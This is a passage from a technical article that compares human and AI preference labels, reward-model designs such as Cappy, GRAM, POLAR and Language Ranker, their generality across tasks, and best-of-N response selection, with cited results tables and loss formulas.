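$$\text{loss} = -0.7 \log \sigma(d) - 0.3 \log \sigma(-d)$$

This is lowest when the reward model also predicts 70%, a score difference of about 0.85. A human label is the special case with weights of 1 and 0.

For each task, the researchers trained one reward model on the human labels and one on the AI labels, then trained a policy with each. In the table, accuracy is how often the reward model agreed with new human comparisons. The policy result is how often people preferred the policy's responses to the starting model's. For harmless dialogue, it is the share of responses that people judged harmless. The starting model's share was 64%.

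| Task | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, AI labels | Policy result, human labels | Policy result, AI labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% | 88% |

The reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels, but the policies trained with them did about as well on two tasks and better on the third. When people compared the two summarization policies directly, each won half the time.

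AI labels from PaLM 2 Large matched the human summary labels 78% of the time, slightly more often than the human annotators agreed with each other. That figure covers only pairs where the annotator had a strong preference, which should be easier to label, so it probably overstates the quality of the AI labels. On helpful dialogue, agreement was 69% at best.

More labels from the same model won't fix a systematic difference from human preferences. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines AI labels as biased when the AI's probability of preferring a response differs from people's. If people prefer a response 40% of the time and the AI prefers it 70% of the time, a million more AI labels will only give a more precise estimate of the 70%. Having the model judge the same pair repeatedly doesn't remove the bias either. The model that labeled pairs for Banerjee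 and colleagues matched its own majority choice 92% of the time on helpfulness, but it could still consistently disagree with people.

### Which labels to buy

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI labels at equal cost. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, so their results are only about the data. For $1,000, a developer gets 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic conversations about helpfulness. At every shared budget up to $1,000, the synthetic data did at least as well as the human data. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat their best synthetic result on helpfulness, but none did on summaries.

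Some of this advantage may not come from the labels. Training began by imitating the preferred responses, and a recent model had written the synthetic ones, while the human summary comparisons date from 2020. A language model also judged the results. It agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other, but the researchers checked only 50 comparisons per task.

Liu and colleagues had less success with AI labels alone. They compared several ways of filtering pairs from public datasets before adding them to the training data. Filtering by language models raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. This doesn't necessarily contradict the RLAIF result. Language models had already labeled much of the public data, so checking it with similar models may have added little information.

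Language models did better when the prompt included similar human-labeled pairs. The table shows how often each method matched the labels from the strict procedure.

| Labeling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models guided by similar human-labeled pairs | 93% | 84% |

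The strict procedure allowed annotators to use language models, which may favor the guided models. Still, the result suggests that a human label can be useful well beyond the pair it was assigned to.

The final reward models trained on 26 million pairs. People fully checked fewer than 500,000 of these, and a reward model trained only on human-checked pairs helped decide which of the others to keep. The main 8-billion-parameter version averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model in the comparison, a 70-billion-parameter model, averaged 73.8.

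For planning, Liu and colleagues suggest prices of $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a guided AI label and $0.01 for an automatically filtered pair. At those prices, $50,000 buys either 100,000 human labels or a mix of 50,000 human labels, 300,000 guided AI labels and a million filtered pairs.

Developers can also try to get more from each label. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) studies how to choose which response pairs to label. The paper uses a language model as the annotator to keep costs down, but its stated goal is not to fully replace human judgments.

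### Reusing someone else's reward model

A developer can avoid labeling altogether by downloading a reward model. Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon did this in the last of eight training stages for Rufus-Air, a language model with 106 billion parameters. They took 75,815 prompts from Anthropic's comparisons and ignored the human preferences that came with them. The policy generated new responses, and one of Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter reward models scored them, with a penalty for excessive length.

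On Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark on which a language model compares responses with those of an older GPT-4, Rufus-Air's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the other benchmarks the researchers monitored, in mathematics and instruction following, changed by at most 1.3 points. These results don't include human judgments of the responses.

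Reuse worked only for some prompts. With HelpSteer3's more complex instructions, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The researchers also excluded prompts with detailed constraints or tool use, because the reward model couldn't score the responses reliably. For such prompts, a developer still needs new comparisons or another source of reward, such as automatic checks.

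Rufus-Air's reward was free of new labeling costs because Liu and colleagues had already done nine months of annotation.

### Reward models trained on web text

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, did without preference labels from either people or language models. They cut passages of web text about mathematics in two and treated the first part as a prompt. The real continuation counts as the preferred response, and the continuations of the other passages in the same batch count as rejected. For a batch of *B* passages with prompts *p* and continuations *r*, the reward model's scores *s* have to minimize

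$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j\neq i} -\log\sigma\big(s(p_i,r_i)-s(p_i,r_j)\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss averaged over every pair. A batch of 32 passages gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons. Training also penalizes scores far from zero, because noisy labels can push scores to extremes.

Like Cappy's mismatched answers, many of the rejected continuations are easy to reject just because they are off topic. The gain therefore depended on how the researchers cut the text. Cutting only between sentences raised the average score on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick good responses, by 0.8 points, while allowing cuts in the middle of a sentence raised it by 7.7 points. Fan and colleagues explain that cutting between sentences forced them to discard much of the text, so each batch mixed unrelated passages. The other method kept neighboring passages from the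 same source together, and their continuations are harder to tell apart.

The method uses only 11 million tokens of text, but the resulting models are much weaker than those trained on curated comparisons. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way scored 36.2 on RewardBench 2, while Liu and colleagues' reward model, based on a Llama of the same size, scored 74.7.

Fan and colleagues also used a 7-billion-parameter version to train policies on mathematics. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a small policy improved from 26.8% to 42.0%, about the same as with one of Liu and colleagues' reward models (41.9%). A control model, identical but with no reward training and a randomly initialized output layer, brought the policy to 39.9%, so reward training on web text accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points gained. In the three other combinations of policy and problem set, the trained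 reward model beat the control by 0.7 to 1.1 points.

This kind of label also doesn't guarantee that the preferred response is good, because the real continuation is just what the writer wrote next. If a web page contains a faulty proof, the rest of that proof counts as the preferred response.

### What human comparisons still supply

Suppose a user asks for a message to a friend whose father has died. One response is short and plain, and the other is warmer but longer. There is no correct answer to check them against. A language model can choose between the two, but we can only find out whether people agree with its choice by asking them.

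How much a developer loses by not asking depends on what the annotators are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles:

- **Extension.** Annotators apply the developer's own standards to cases the developer has no time to judge. A language model with the same guidelines could do this, and the developer could check a sample of its labels.
- **Evidence.** Annotators provide evidence about a fact, or about what a community thinks. On facts, a language model with a search engine may do better than most people. On what a community thinks, it can only make a prediction, which someone has to check against the community.
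- **Authority.** A representative group of people decides how the system should behave, and the decision counts because of who they are. A language model has no such standing, even if it predicts the group's votes perfectly.

Paid annotation often falls short of the authority role too. Fewer than 20 annotators, some of whom also wrote the paper, labeled Liu and colleagues' pairs. They prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded the ones they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure may miss minority preferences. So the reward model behind Rufus-Air probably learned least from the choices where human judgment is hardest to replace.

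Researchers also use human comparisons to test whether cheaper labels work. To show that RLAIF could match RLHF, Lee, Phatale and colleagues had people judge the responses to about 2,000 prompts, with three people for each.

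## How far beyond its training tasks does each kind of model work?

Tan and colleagues also claim that Cappy works on a wider range of tasks than earlier rankers, which each handled only question answering or only summarization. But a scorer can be general in several ways, and success in one is weak evidence of success in the others.

A scorer trained to judge sentences built from three given words, as in the skier prompt, might also judge a new type of task well, such as translation. It might also handle unfamiliar prompts of the same type, such as prompts in French, or sentences from a language model whose writing it never saw in training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* similarly distinguishes changes of domain, question and response.

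### Cappy and a reward model on eleven unseen tasks

The Cappy paper contains one direct comparison with a reward model. Tan and colleagues used 11 language-understanding tasks of types missing from Cappy's training data, without fine-tuning Cappy on any of them. Every question has a fixed set of answers. In five of the tasks, for example, the model decides whether one statement follows from another. Cappy scores each option together with the question and picks the highest-scoring one. The ordinary language models in the comparison picked the option they gave the highest probability.

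| Model | Parameters | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T0 | 11 billion | 58.2% |
| Cappy, large version | 360 million | 56.6% |
| OPT-IML, largest version | 175 billion | 56.5% |
| RLHF reward model, large version | 435 million | 53.3% |
| BART0, large version | 400 million | 50.2% |
| Cappy, small version | 120 million | 49.9% |
| RLHF reward model, small version | 185 million | 43.6% |

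T0 is the most informative comparison for Cappy because both models learned from the same 39 datasets. T0 learned to write the reference answers, while Cappy learned to score them against worse ones. Cappy came within 1.6 points of T0 at about a thirtieth of the size. Tan and colleagues attribute this result to the contrast between good and bad responses in Cappy's training.

The comparison with the reward model is harder to interpret. Most of these tasks offer two or three options, so guessing would average about 42%. The large reward model's improvement over guessing was more than three-quarters of Cappy's. It also beat BART0, a language model of similar size built for this kind of task. That seems a good result for a model with no training on multiple-choice questions.

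Cappy's pretraining data included classification questions with every option scored, so it had been trained on the format of the test tasks, though not on the tasks themselves. The page for OpenAssistant's reward model, *Reward model trained from human feedback*, lists four training sets: answers to questions that need a web search, summaries, responses to synthetic instructions, and Anthropic's dialogues. These cover more than chat, but the responses are all free text.

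The difference in format may matter a lot. A reader can tell that a rambling summary is worse than a clear one without seeing the original post, but can't choose between "Yes" and "No" without reading the question. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested the same OpenAssistant model in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* and found that its accuracy fell less than they expected when they replaced prompts with random words. A reward model that relies so heavily on the response would be at a disadvantage on multiple-choice questions.

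This reward model is also a weak representative of its kind. On held-out data, it agreed with the recorded preference for 69% of Anthropic's dialogues and 62% of the web answers. It reached 99.9% on the synthetic instructions, but OpenAssistant suspects that a surface pattern reveals which response is better. The page also lists a smaller model, probably the 185-million-parameter one in the table, which agreed with the recorded preference for only 54.5% of the dialogues. The larger model learned so little about the preferences in its own training data that its results are weak evidence of how well such preferences transfer.

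Tan and colleagues tested only one family of reward models. Cappy and the reward models also started from different pretrained networks, so the 3.3-point gap could come from the labels, the task format, the starting network or a combination of these.

The reverse comparison would test Cappy on the kind of request that reward models are built for, such as the Cappy paper's example, "I have to make a difficult decision. What should I do?" Tan and colleagues see no significant obstacle to applying their method to such requests, but they leave this to future work. There is little reason for confidence that it would work, because Cappy's labels are based on word overlap, and two equally good pieces of advice may share hardly any words.

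### Scorers built for one task

Tan and colleagues contrast Cappy with rankers such as SummaReranker, for summaries, and RankQA, for answers to questions. A ranker of this kind can't judge a poem, but its training can focus on the mistakes that matter in its task.

Agarwal and colleagues tested ToolRM and eight general reward models on 1,500 pairs of correct and incorrect tool calls. The general models had 3 to 70 billion parameters and had all scored high on an established reward-model benchmark, but most did poorly on tool calls. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of ToolRM beat all eight, as well as six large language models prompted to act as judges.

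But all of those judges got more than 80% right without being trained to judge tool calls. General reward models may therefore have failed because of what they learned from preferences between pieces of prose, rather than because judging tool calls requires a specialized model.

ToolRM is narrow in its type of task but generalizes fairly well across tools and language models. It improved the choice of calls on benchmarks with other tools, and it helped models from families that had supplied none of its training examples, although the gains were small for the largest models. Longer conversations were a partial exception. An 8-billion-parameter model's score on multi-turn tasks fell from 67% to about 62% when ToolRM chose among its outputs, even though nearly half of ToolRM's training pairs came from such conversations.

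### New prompts and new writers

LeVine and colleagues measured the effects of unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses separately. They used Stiennon and colleagues' dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, which is part of the OpenAssistant model's training data, and machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They then measured how often the model still preferred the summary that people had chosen.

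| Post | Summaries | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Translating the summaries reduced accuracy about three times as much as translating the post. The model also became more overconfident when the summaries were in another language. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the machine translation, which can blur the differences that made people prefer one summary over the other.

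Translation is only a proxy for a more common change, in which a different language model writes the responses. For instance, Llama models tend to write fewer, more structured reasoning steps, while Qwen models write longer responses. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* cites an accuracy drop of up to 7% from such a change for implicit reward models, which are scorers derived from a policy trained with DPO.

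A scorer doesn't always get worse when it scores answers from a new model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that outputs the probability that an answer is correct. These probabilities were adjusted using answers from four language models, and the judge was then frozen and used to train a fifth, Qwen3-1.7B. All 25,600 answers in each run were checked against an answer key that the judge had no access to. The judge's average reward never exceeded the trained model's true accuracy, even as the answers changed during training. This is encouraging, but it covers only one small model and questions with definite answers.

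### Generative reward models

The reward models described so far are discriminative, which means they use a new final layer to turn the language model's internal state into a score. A generative reward model keeps the original final layer. It reads a prompt and two responses, and is asked to write "A" if the first response is better and "B" if the second is. The probabilities it gives the two letters are its judgment.

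*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two designs using the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the same 400,000 preference comparisons. It tested each on held-out comparisons from the training collection and on two outside benchmarks. *RewardBench* (2024) covers chat, reasoning and safety, and HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| Reward model | Same collection | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
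| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discriminative | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Generative | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |

The discriminative model did better than the generative model on familiar data and worse on unfamiliar data. Scores are comparable only within a column, because the outside benchmarks are easier. A 3-billion-parameter Llama showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues suggest that a discriminative model can easily overfit when it only has to map a response to a number, while a generative model's longer and more varied inputs force it to learn something more general.

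The result could also arise because the generative model receives both responses at once while the discriminative model scores them separately, a difference the experiment doesn't isolate. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found a related pattern in value models, which predict the eventual reward from unfinished work. On problems similar to the training data, the generative version had a modestly lower error than the discriminative one, and on much harder competition problems its squared error was less than half as large.

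GRAM is a generative reward model with an extra stage of training that needs no preference labels. For a prompt *x* and two responses *a* and *b*, it first learns to write both responses, by minimizing

$$-\log \pi(a, b \mid x)$$

where π is the probability the model gives to that text. Only then does it learn from preferences, with a target of 90% for the better response instead of 100%. This softer target raised the ordinary generative model's RewardBench score by only 0.7 points when used alone, so most of GRAM's 5.1-point gain seems to need the first stage.

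Wang and colleagues also tested whether the unlabeled text has to resemble the eventual task. They trained versions of GRAM on 100,000 unlabeled pairs, then on 5,000 labeled comparisons of summaries.

| Unlabeled pairs | Accuracy on summaries |
| --- | --- |
| None | 56.5% |
| General, with summaries removed | 67.4% |
| General, including summaries | 71.6% |
| Only summaries | 74.7% |

Well over half of the gain came from text about other tasks, which is good evidence that some of what the model learns is general. The rest depended on training on the right kind of text.

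In another test, GRAM reached 75.6% with only 3,000 summary comparisons, while a reward model trained on all 92,000 reached 77.8%. GRAM had already been trained on 400,000 general preference comparisons, some of which were probably about summaries, so the result doesn't show that 3,000 labels are enough from scratch.

### Pretraining on who wrote what

POLAR goes further and pretrains a reward model on labels that contain no judgment of quality. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, sampled responses from a large pool of language models. For each prompt, they took two responses from one model, *a₁* and *a₂*, and one from another, *b*. POLAR reads two responses at a time and scores how likely they are to come from the same source. Its loss is the familiar Bradley-Terry loss:

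$$-\log \sigma\big(r(a_1, a_2) - r(a_1, b)\big)$$

A program can produce such labels without limit, for any kind of prompt, because it knows which model wrote each response.

The next stage adds human rankings of three responses to each prompt. The best response becomes the reference, and POLAR learns to score the second-best as closer to the reference than the worst. POLAR therefore needs a good reference for every prompt when it scores new responses, whereas Cappy and ordinary reward models need none after training.

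Dou and colleagues tested POLAR on 3,162 questions with ranked responses. POLAR received the best response as a reference and had to score the second-best above the third. The 7-billion-parameter version was right 81.0% of the time on science and technology questions and 85.5% on creative writing, against 54.8% and 57.9% for earlier reward models. The earlier models could also receive the reference in their prompts if that helped, but their developers hadn't trained them to use one. A version of POLAR without the pretraining was also competitive on this test, so much of the lead probably comes from the reference and training to use it.

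The pretraining mattered more when Dou and colleagues used the scores to train policies. The table gives results for InternLM3-8B, averaged over 20 benchmarks. All three reward models have 7 billion parameters and learned from the same human rankings.

| Reward model used in training | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 56.5 |
| Ordinary reward model | 59.7 |
| With a reference, no pretraining | 60.8 |
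| POLAR, with both | 63.2 |

The 2.4-point gain from pretraining came mainly from general tasks, which improved by 6.2 points, and instruction following, which improved by 5.0. Coding, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge each improved by less than 1.5.

POLAR also avoided a weakness of the other reward models, which often made a policy better at general tasks but worse at others. For example, a Llama policy's coding score fell from 70.7 to 58.6 after training with one 20-billion-parameter reward model. The larger version of POLAR raised the average score in all six groups of tasks for all four policies tested.

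### What benchmarks reveal about scope

An average score can hide large differences between tasks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users, in six domains. In five of the domains, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow.

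The best model in their June 2025 results was an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Liu and colleagues, which averaged 84.1. The table compares it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model prompted to act as a judge.

| Domain | Best reward model | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Several correct answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
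| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 |

Both were weakest on instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", which a short program can check perfectly.

Reward models can also miss a whole aspect of quality. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) froze several reward models and trained a simple classifier on the internal state of each one to see which aspects of a response it could recover. With one 13-billion-parameter reward model, the classifier told helpful from unhelpful responses 74.5% of the time, the best result in the comparison, but harmful from harmless ones only 54.5% of the time. A much smaller reward model gave exactly the same result on harm, so 54.5% is probably the score for always giving the more common answer. An ordinary chat model with 13 billion parameters gave 78.1% on the same test.

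Benchmark scores are a better guide to a reward model's usefulness for selecting responses than for training. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the RewardBench 2 scores of 113 reward models and how well they chose among 16 responses on other tasks. In training, reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, provided they were well matched to the policy. Reward models that started from a different version of the language model than the policy often failed to improve it at all, even with top scores.

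*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also reports that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse training results. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found a negative correlation for RewardBench 2 as well, and found that accuracy on the policy's own training prompts predicted training results better. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the most accurate version of a judge did not train the best policy. A high benchmark score is therefore decent evidence that a reward model can select responses across many tasks, but poor evidence that it can train any given policy on them.

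### Does scope come from the data or the labels?

Breadth of training data matters. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two collections of preferences, one better for safety and staying on topic and the other better for factual accuracy. Combining the collections gave a higher average score than either alone for every language model they started from.

But some of a reward model's scope comes from the model it was built on, not from its preference training. In mathematics, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat those built on Llama models ten times as large, whichever preference collection they were trained on. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) also found large differences when researchers changed only the starting model. This is another reason to be careful with the Cappy comparison, where the starting models differed.

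A reward model trained on a narrow dataset can also work well beyond its training tasks if it has other sources of information. *OpenReward* (2025) describes a reward model that retrieves evidence before judging long answers. It was trained on only 27,000 examples, yet it beat strong competitors on benchmarks unlike its training data. The paper credits both the retrieval and the difficult training examples.

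Whether the labels are human or automatic seems to matter less directly. Cappy and ToolRM both learned from automatic labels, but Cappy covers many types of task and ToolRM covers only one. A reward model trained on human labels can be just as narrow, such as one trained only on summaries. Cappy's better result on the eleven tasks is easier to explain by its 39 training datasets, many in the same format as the test, than by the absence of human annotators.

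Labels limit which tasks a developer can include, and Cappy's kind of label works only for tasks with reference answers. POLAR's labels cover any prompt because they don't record which response is better, but Dou and colleagues had to add human rankings before using POLAR as a reward model.

To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train the same network twice on the prompts from Cappy's 39 datasets, once with Rouge-L scores and once with human comparisons. Tan and colleagues had no human comparisons for those prompts. At the prices in the previous section, even one comparison for each of a million prompts would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

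## How much does each help in choosing the best of several responses?

Best-of-N selection keeps the response with the highest score, so the gaps between scores and the order of the losing responses don't matter. For the four skier sentences, scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2 lead to the same choice as 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

Selection only compares responses to the same prompt, so a scorer can look accurate overall and still choose badly. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 rate four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. The ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with reference quality scores across all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. About three-quarters of the variation in GPT-5's ratings came from differences between prompts, since some prompts get better responses than others from every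 model. Recognizing those prompts raises the overall correlation but doesn't help with choosing a response.

GPT-5 picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its choices achieved 21% of the improvement over random choices that perfect choices would have achieved. Ties were part of the problem, because a tie for the top rating leaves the choice to chance. GPT-5 used only about 20 different ratings and gave both responses the same rating in two-thirds of pairs. Reward models that output a decimal number should rarely produce ties, so this weakness mostly affects language models that write out their ratings.

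### From two responses to many

Suppose a language model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and writes two independent answers. When one is right and the other wrong, the scorer scores the right one higher 75% of the time.

| Answers | Probability | Chance of selecting a right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 16% | 100% |
| One right, one wrong | 48% | 75% |
| Both wrong | 36% | 0% |

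The selected answer is right 52% of the time (16% + 36%). Choosing at random would give 40% and a perfect judge 64%, so this scorer achieves half of the possible improvement over random choice.

If each answer is right with probability *p* and the scorer tells right from wrong with probability *a*, the gain over choosing at random is

$$p(1-p)(2a-1)$$

In the example, this is 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12. The gain is largest when *p* is one half, because a mixed pair is then most likely. For an easy question with *p* = 0.95, the same scorer adds only 2.4 percentage points. The second answer helps only if *a* is above one half. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) gives the same condition.

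A perfect judge fails only if every answer is wrong. If each answer independently has a probability *p* = 0.4 of being correct, it succeeds 99.4% of the time with ten answers. An ordinary scorer may improve much more slowly as answers are added, or get worse, because its choice increasingly depends on the most extreme scores.

Yano and colleagues illustrate this with normally distributed scores. Suppose correct answers have an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while incorrect answers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3. A correct answer then beats an incorrect one about 73% of the time, so a second sample helps. But the scores of incorrect answers are more spread out, so with enough samples the highest score will probably belong to one of them. The highest of *N* scores is roughly the mean plus the standard deviation times √(2 ln *N*), which gives a crossing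 point of

$$N^* \approx \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_{\text{correct}}-\mu_{\text{incorrect}})^2}{2(\sigma_{\text{incorrect}}-\sigma_{\text{correct}})^2}\right)$$

Here μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation, and the result is about 260 samples. This estimate is rough because it ignores the share of answers that are correct, and because it marks where the highest incorrect score reaches the highest correct one, which isn't exactly where accuracy peaks. As the number of samples grows without limit, the chance of selecting a correct answer approaches zero, even though correct answers score higher on average.

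### Cappy on BIG-Bench

Tan and colleagues' main test of selection used the same 45 BIG-Bench tasks as the ablation described earlier, and Cappy again chose among 17 responses from FLAN-T5. Four sampling methods produced four responses each, and beam search, which looks for a highly probable response, produced one. The table shows the average Rouge-L of the chosen responses for FLAN-T5-XXL (11 billion parameters).

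| Responses to choose from | FLAN-T5's own likelihood | Cappy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 26.90 | 26.90 |
| 4 | 31.15 | 33.64 |
| 17 | 32.02 | 36.93 |

(The ablation gives 36.56 for what appears to be the same setup.)

Going from four responses to 17 added 3.3 points with Cappy but only 0.9 with FLAN-T5's own likelihood. The comparison is imperfect because the four responses all came from one sampling method and the 17 came from five. Still, Cappy's advantage showed no sign of shrinking, and on most tasks it was about 5 points.

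Cappy did clearly worse on three tasks: doing simple arithmetic, answering questions that may not contain enough information, and choosing which words in a list go best with a given word, such as "mammoth" for "prehistoric". Tan and colleagues again attribute these results to abilities that a small scorer lacks, now including memory and common sense.

The main comparison is generous to Cappy in two ways. One is the double use of Rouge-L, for labels and for grading, as in the ablation. The other is that Cappy had 400 steps of fine-tuning on each task, while FLAN-T5 received none of that task's training data. Tan and colleagues also ran versions in which FLAN-T5 could use the data, which makes it possible to estimate how much the fine-tuning matters. These are the results for FLAN-T5-Large, a smaller model in the same family:

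| How FLAN-T5-Large used the task's training data | Own likelihood | Cappy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 24.12 | 30.75 |
| Examples in the prompt | 27.00 | 31.84 |
| Prompt tuning (training a few added input vectors) | 38.43 | 42.71 |
| Full fine-tuning | 46.49 | 48.98 |

Fine-tuning the language model helped far more than adding Cappy, although Cappy added another 2.5 points after fine-tuning. For the largest FLAN-T5, putting examples in the prompt raised the score of its own choices to 36.37, close to Cappy's 36.93. So most of Cappy's 4.9-point lead in the headline result seems to come from having seen the task's data. Tan and colleagues recommend Cappy for developers who lack the memory to fine-tune a large model or who can reach the model only through a company's interface, and they don't claim that it beats fine-tuning.

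### Language Ranker

A separate scorer has to process the prompt and response from scratch, even though the language model that wrote the response has already done so. The ranker in *Language Ranker* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) reuses that work by taking the language model's hidden states as input. These are the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token at every layer. Li and Zhu's math ranker, described earlier, also uses hidden states.

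Ranking takes four steps:

1. The language model reads the prompt, and the ranker keeps the hidden state of the last token, taken from a layer about 60% of the way up.
2. The model writes its responses, and the ranker keeps the same layer's hidden state for the last token of each.
3. A small network compresses each hidden state to 64 numbers.
4. A second small network, the head, compares each response with the prompt and gives it a score.

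The head can be pointwise or listwise. The pointwise version processes each response separately and scores it by the cosine similarity between its vector and the prompt's. The listwise version first processes the prompt and all the responses together in a single Transformer layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the entire ranker has about 300,000 parameters in either form.

The listwise ranker's accuracy depends on which layer of the language model it uses. On MATH, a set of competition problems, its accuracy was 46.3% with the layer 60% of the way up the model, 44.9% with the top layer, and 41.2% with a layer near the bottom. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the top layers specialize in predicting the next token and are less useful as a summary of the whole text.

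The labels are automatic. For every training problem, the language model writes 100 responses, and a program marks each one right or wrong by comparing the final answer, running tests or checking the tool calls. The pointwise head learns to predict these marks. The listwise head trains on groups of ten responses that include at least one right and one wrong. Its target is a probability distribution shared equally among the correct responses, so if two are correct, each has a target *t* of 50% and the others have 0%. The loss measures how far the model's distribution *q* is from this target:

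$$\text{loss} = \sum_k t_k \log\frac{t_k}{q_k}, \qquad q_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where *s* is a response's score and wrong responses contribute nothing to the sum directly. They still matter, because any probability they receive is lost to the correct ones.

Zhang and colleagues compared the rankers with two reward models trained for the same tasks, one built on the 137-million-parameter GPT-2 and one on Llama. Llama wrote ten responses to each test problem. Majority voting, another baseline, chooses the most common final answer and needs no scorer.

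| Method | MATH | Python programs | Tool calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listwise ranker | 46.3% | 54.5% | 32.6% |
| Pointwise ranker | 45.8% | 55.1% | 30.4% |
| Reward model built on Llama | 45.1% | 52.9% | 32.8% |
| Reward model built on GPT-2 | 42.9% | 47.7% | 29.4% |
| Majority voting | 44.9% | 41.9% | 24.6% |
| Beam search, no selection | 40.3% | 42.3% | 27.0% |
| First response | 25.1% | 41.9% | 10.6% |

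The listwise ranker beat the larger reward model on MATH by 12 problems out of 1,000, which is too few to show that it is better. But a ranker with 300,000 parameters did about as well as a reward model with 8 billion. Results were also close for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The listwise ranker scored 81.1% on MATH and a reward model of Qwen's size scored 80.7%, while the reward model was slightly ahead on programs and tool calls.

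These reward models were trained on checked answers, so they aren't RLHF reward models in the usual sense. The experiment held the source of the labels fixed. It shows that a second large model may add little when the first one's hidden states are available, but not whether human or automatic labels make a better selector.

The 21-point gain over the first response on MATH is also less impressive than it looks. To get varied responses, Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.5, which makes improbable words much more common and damaged many of the responses. Beam search alone reached 40.3%, and majority voting, which needs no training, came within 1.4 points of the ranker. The ranker's advantage is clearer on programs and tool calls, where voting works poorly because correct responses can look different.

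For tasks without a checkable answer, Zhang and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, score responses from 0 to 5 and trained on those scores. When the listwise ranker chose among responses from the base version of Llama, which has no instruction tuning, its choices won 30.7% of comparisons against responses from the instruction-tuned version. Choices made by the reward model built on Llama won 31.6%, and always taking the first response won 19.0%.

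Training on the programming problems took the listwise ranker 67 seconds on a CPU and 44 seconds on an A100 GPU. The Llama reward model took 24 minutes on the same GPU. These times include loading the data but presumably not generating the 100 responses per problem. The reward model was also more sensitive to its training settings. Its accuracy on MATH ranged from 41.2% to 45.1% across eight settings, while the listwise ranker's ranged from 45.7% to 46.3% across twelve.

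Zhang and colleagues tested transfer by training a ranker on one of MATH's seven subjects and using it on the others. The largest loss was 5.3 points, when a ranker trained on intermediate algebra chose answers in counting and probability. Transfer between mathematics and programming also worked fairly well:

| Ranker trained on | Accuracy on MATH | Accuracy on programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 46.3% | 51.2% |
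| Programs | 43.4% | 54.5% |

The transferred rankers kept roughly three-quarters or more of the gain over the first response. The high temperature may explain some of this, since a ranker trained on either task could learn to reject garbled text. On MATH, the ranker trained on programs did slightly worse than majority voting.

### PairRanker

Cappy and the pointwise version of Language Ranker score each response alone, while PairRanker, from Jiang and colleagues' LLM-Blender system, reads two together. Its input is a single text containing the prompt and both responses, separated by markers, so every word in one response can influence how the model represents the other. A small output network gives each response a score for that pair, and the difference between the scores is the model's confidence that the first response is better.

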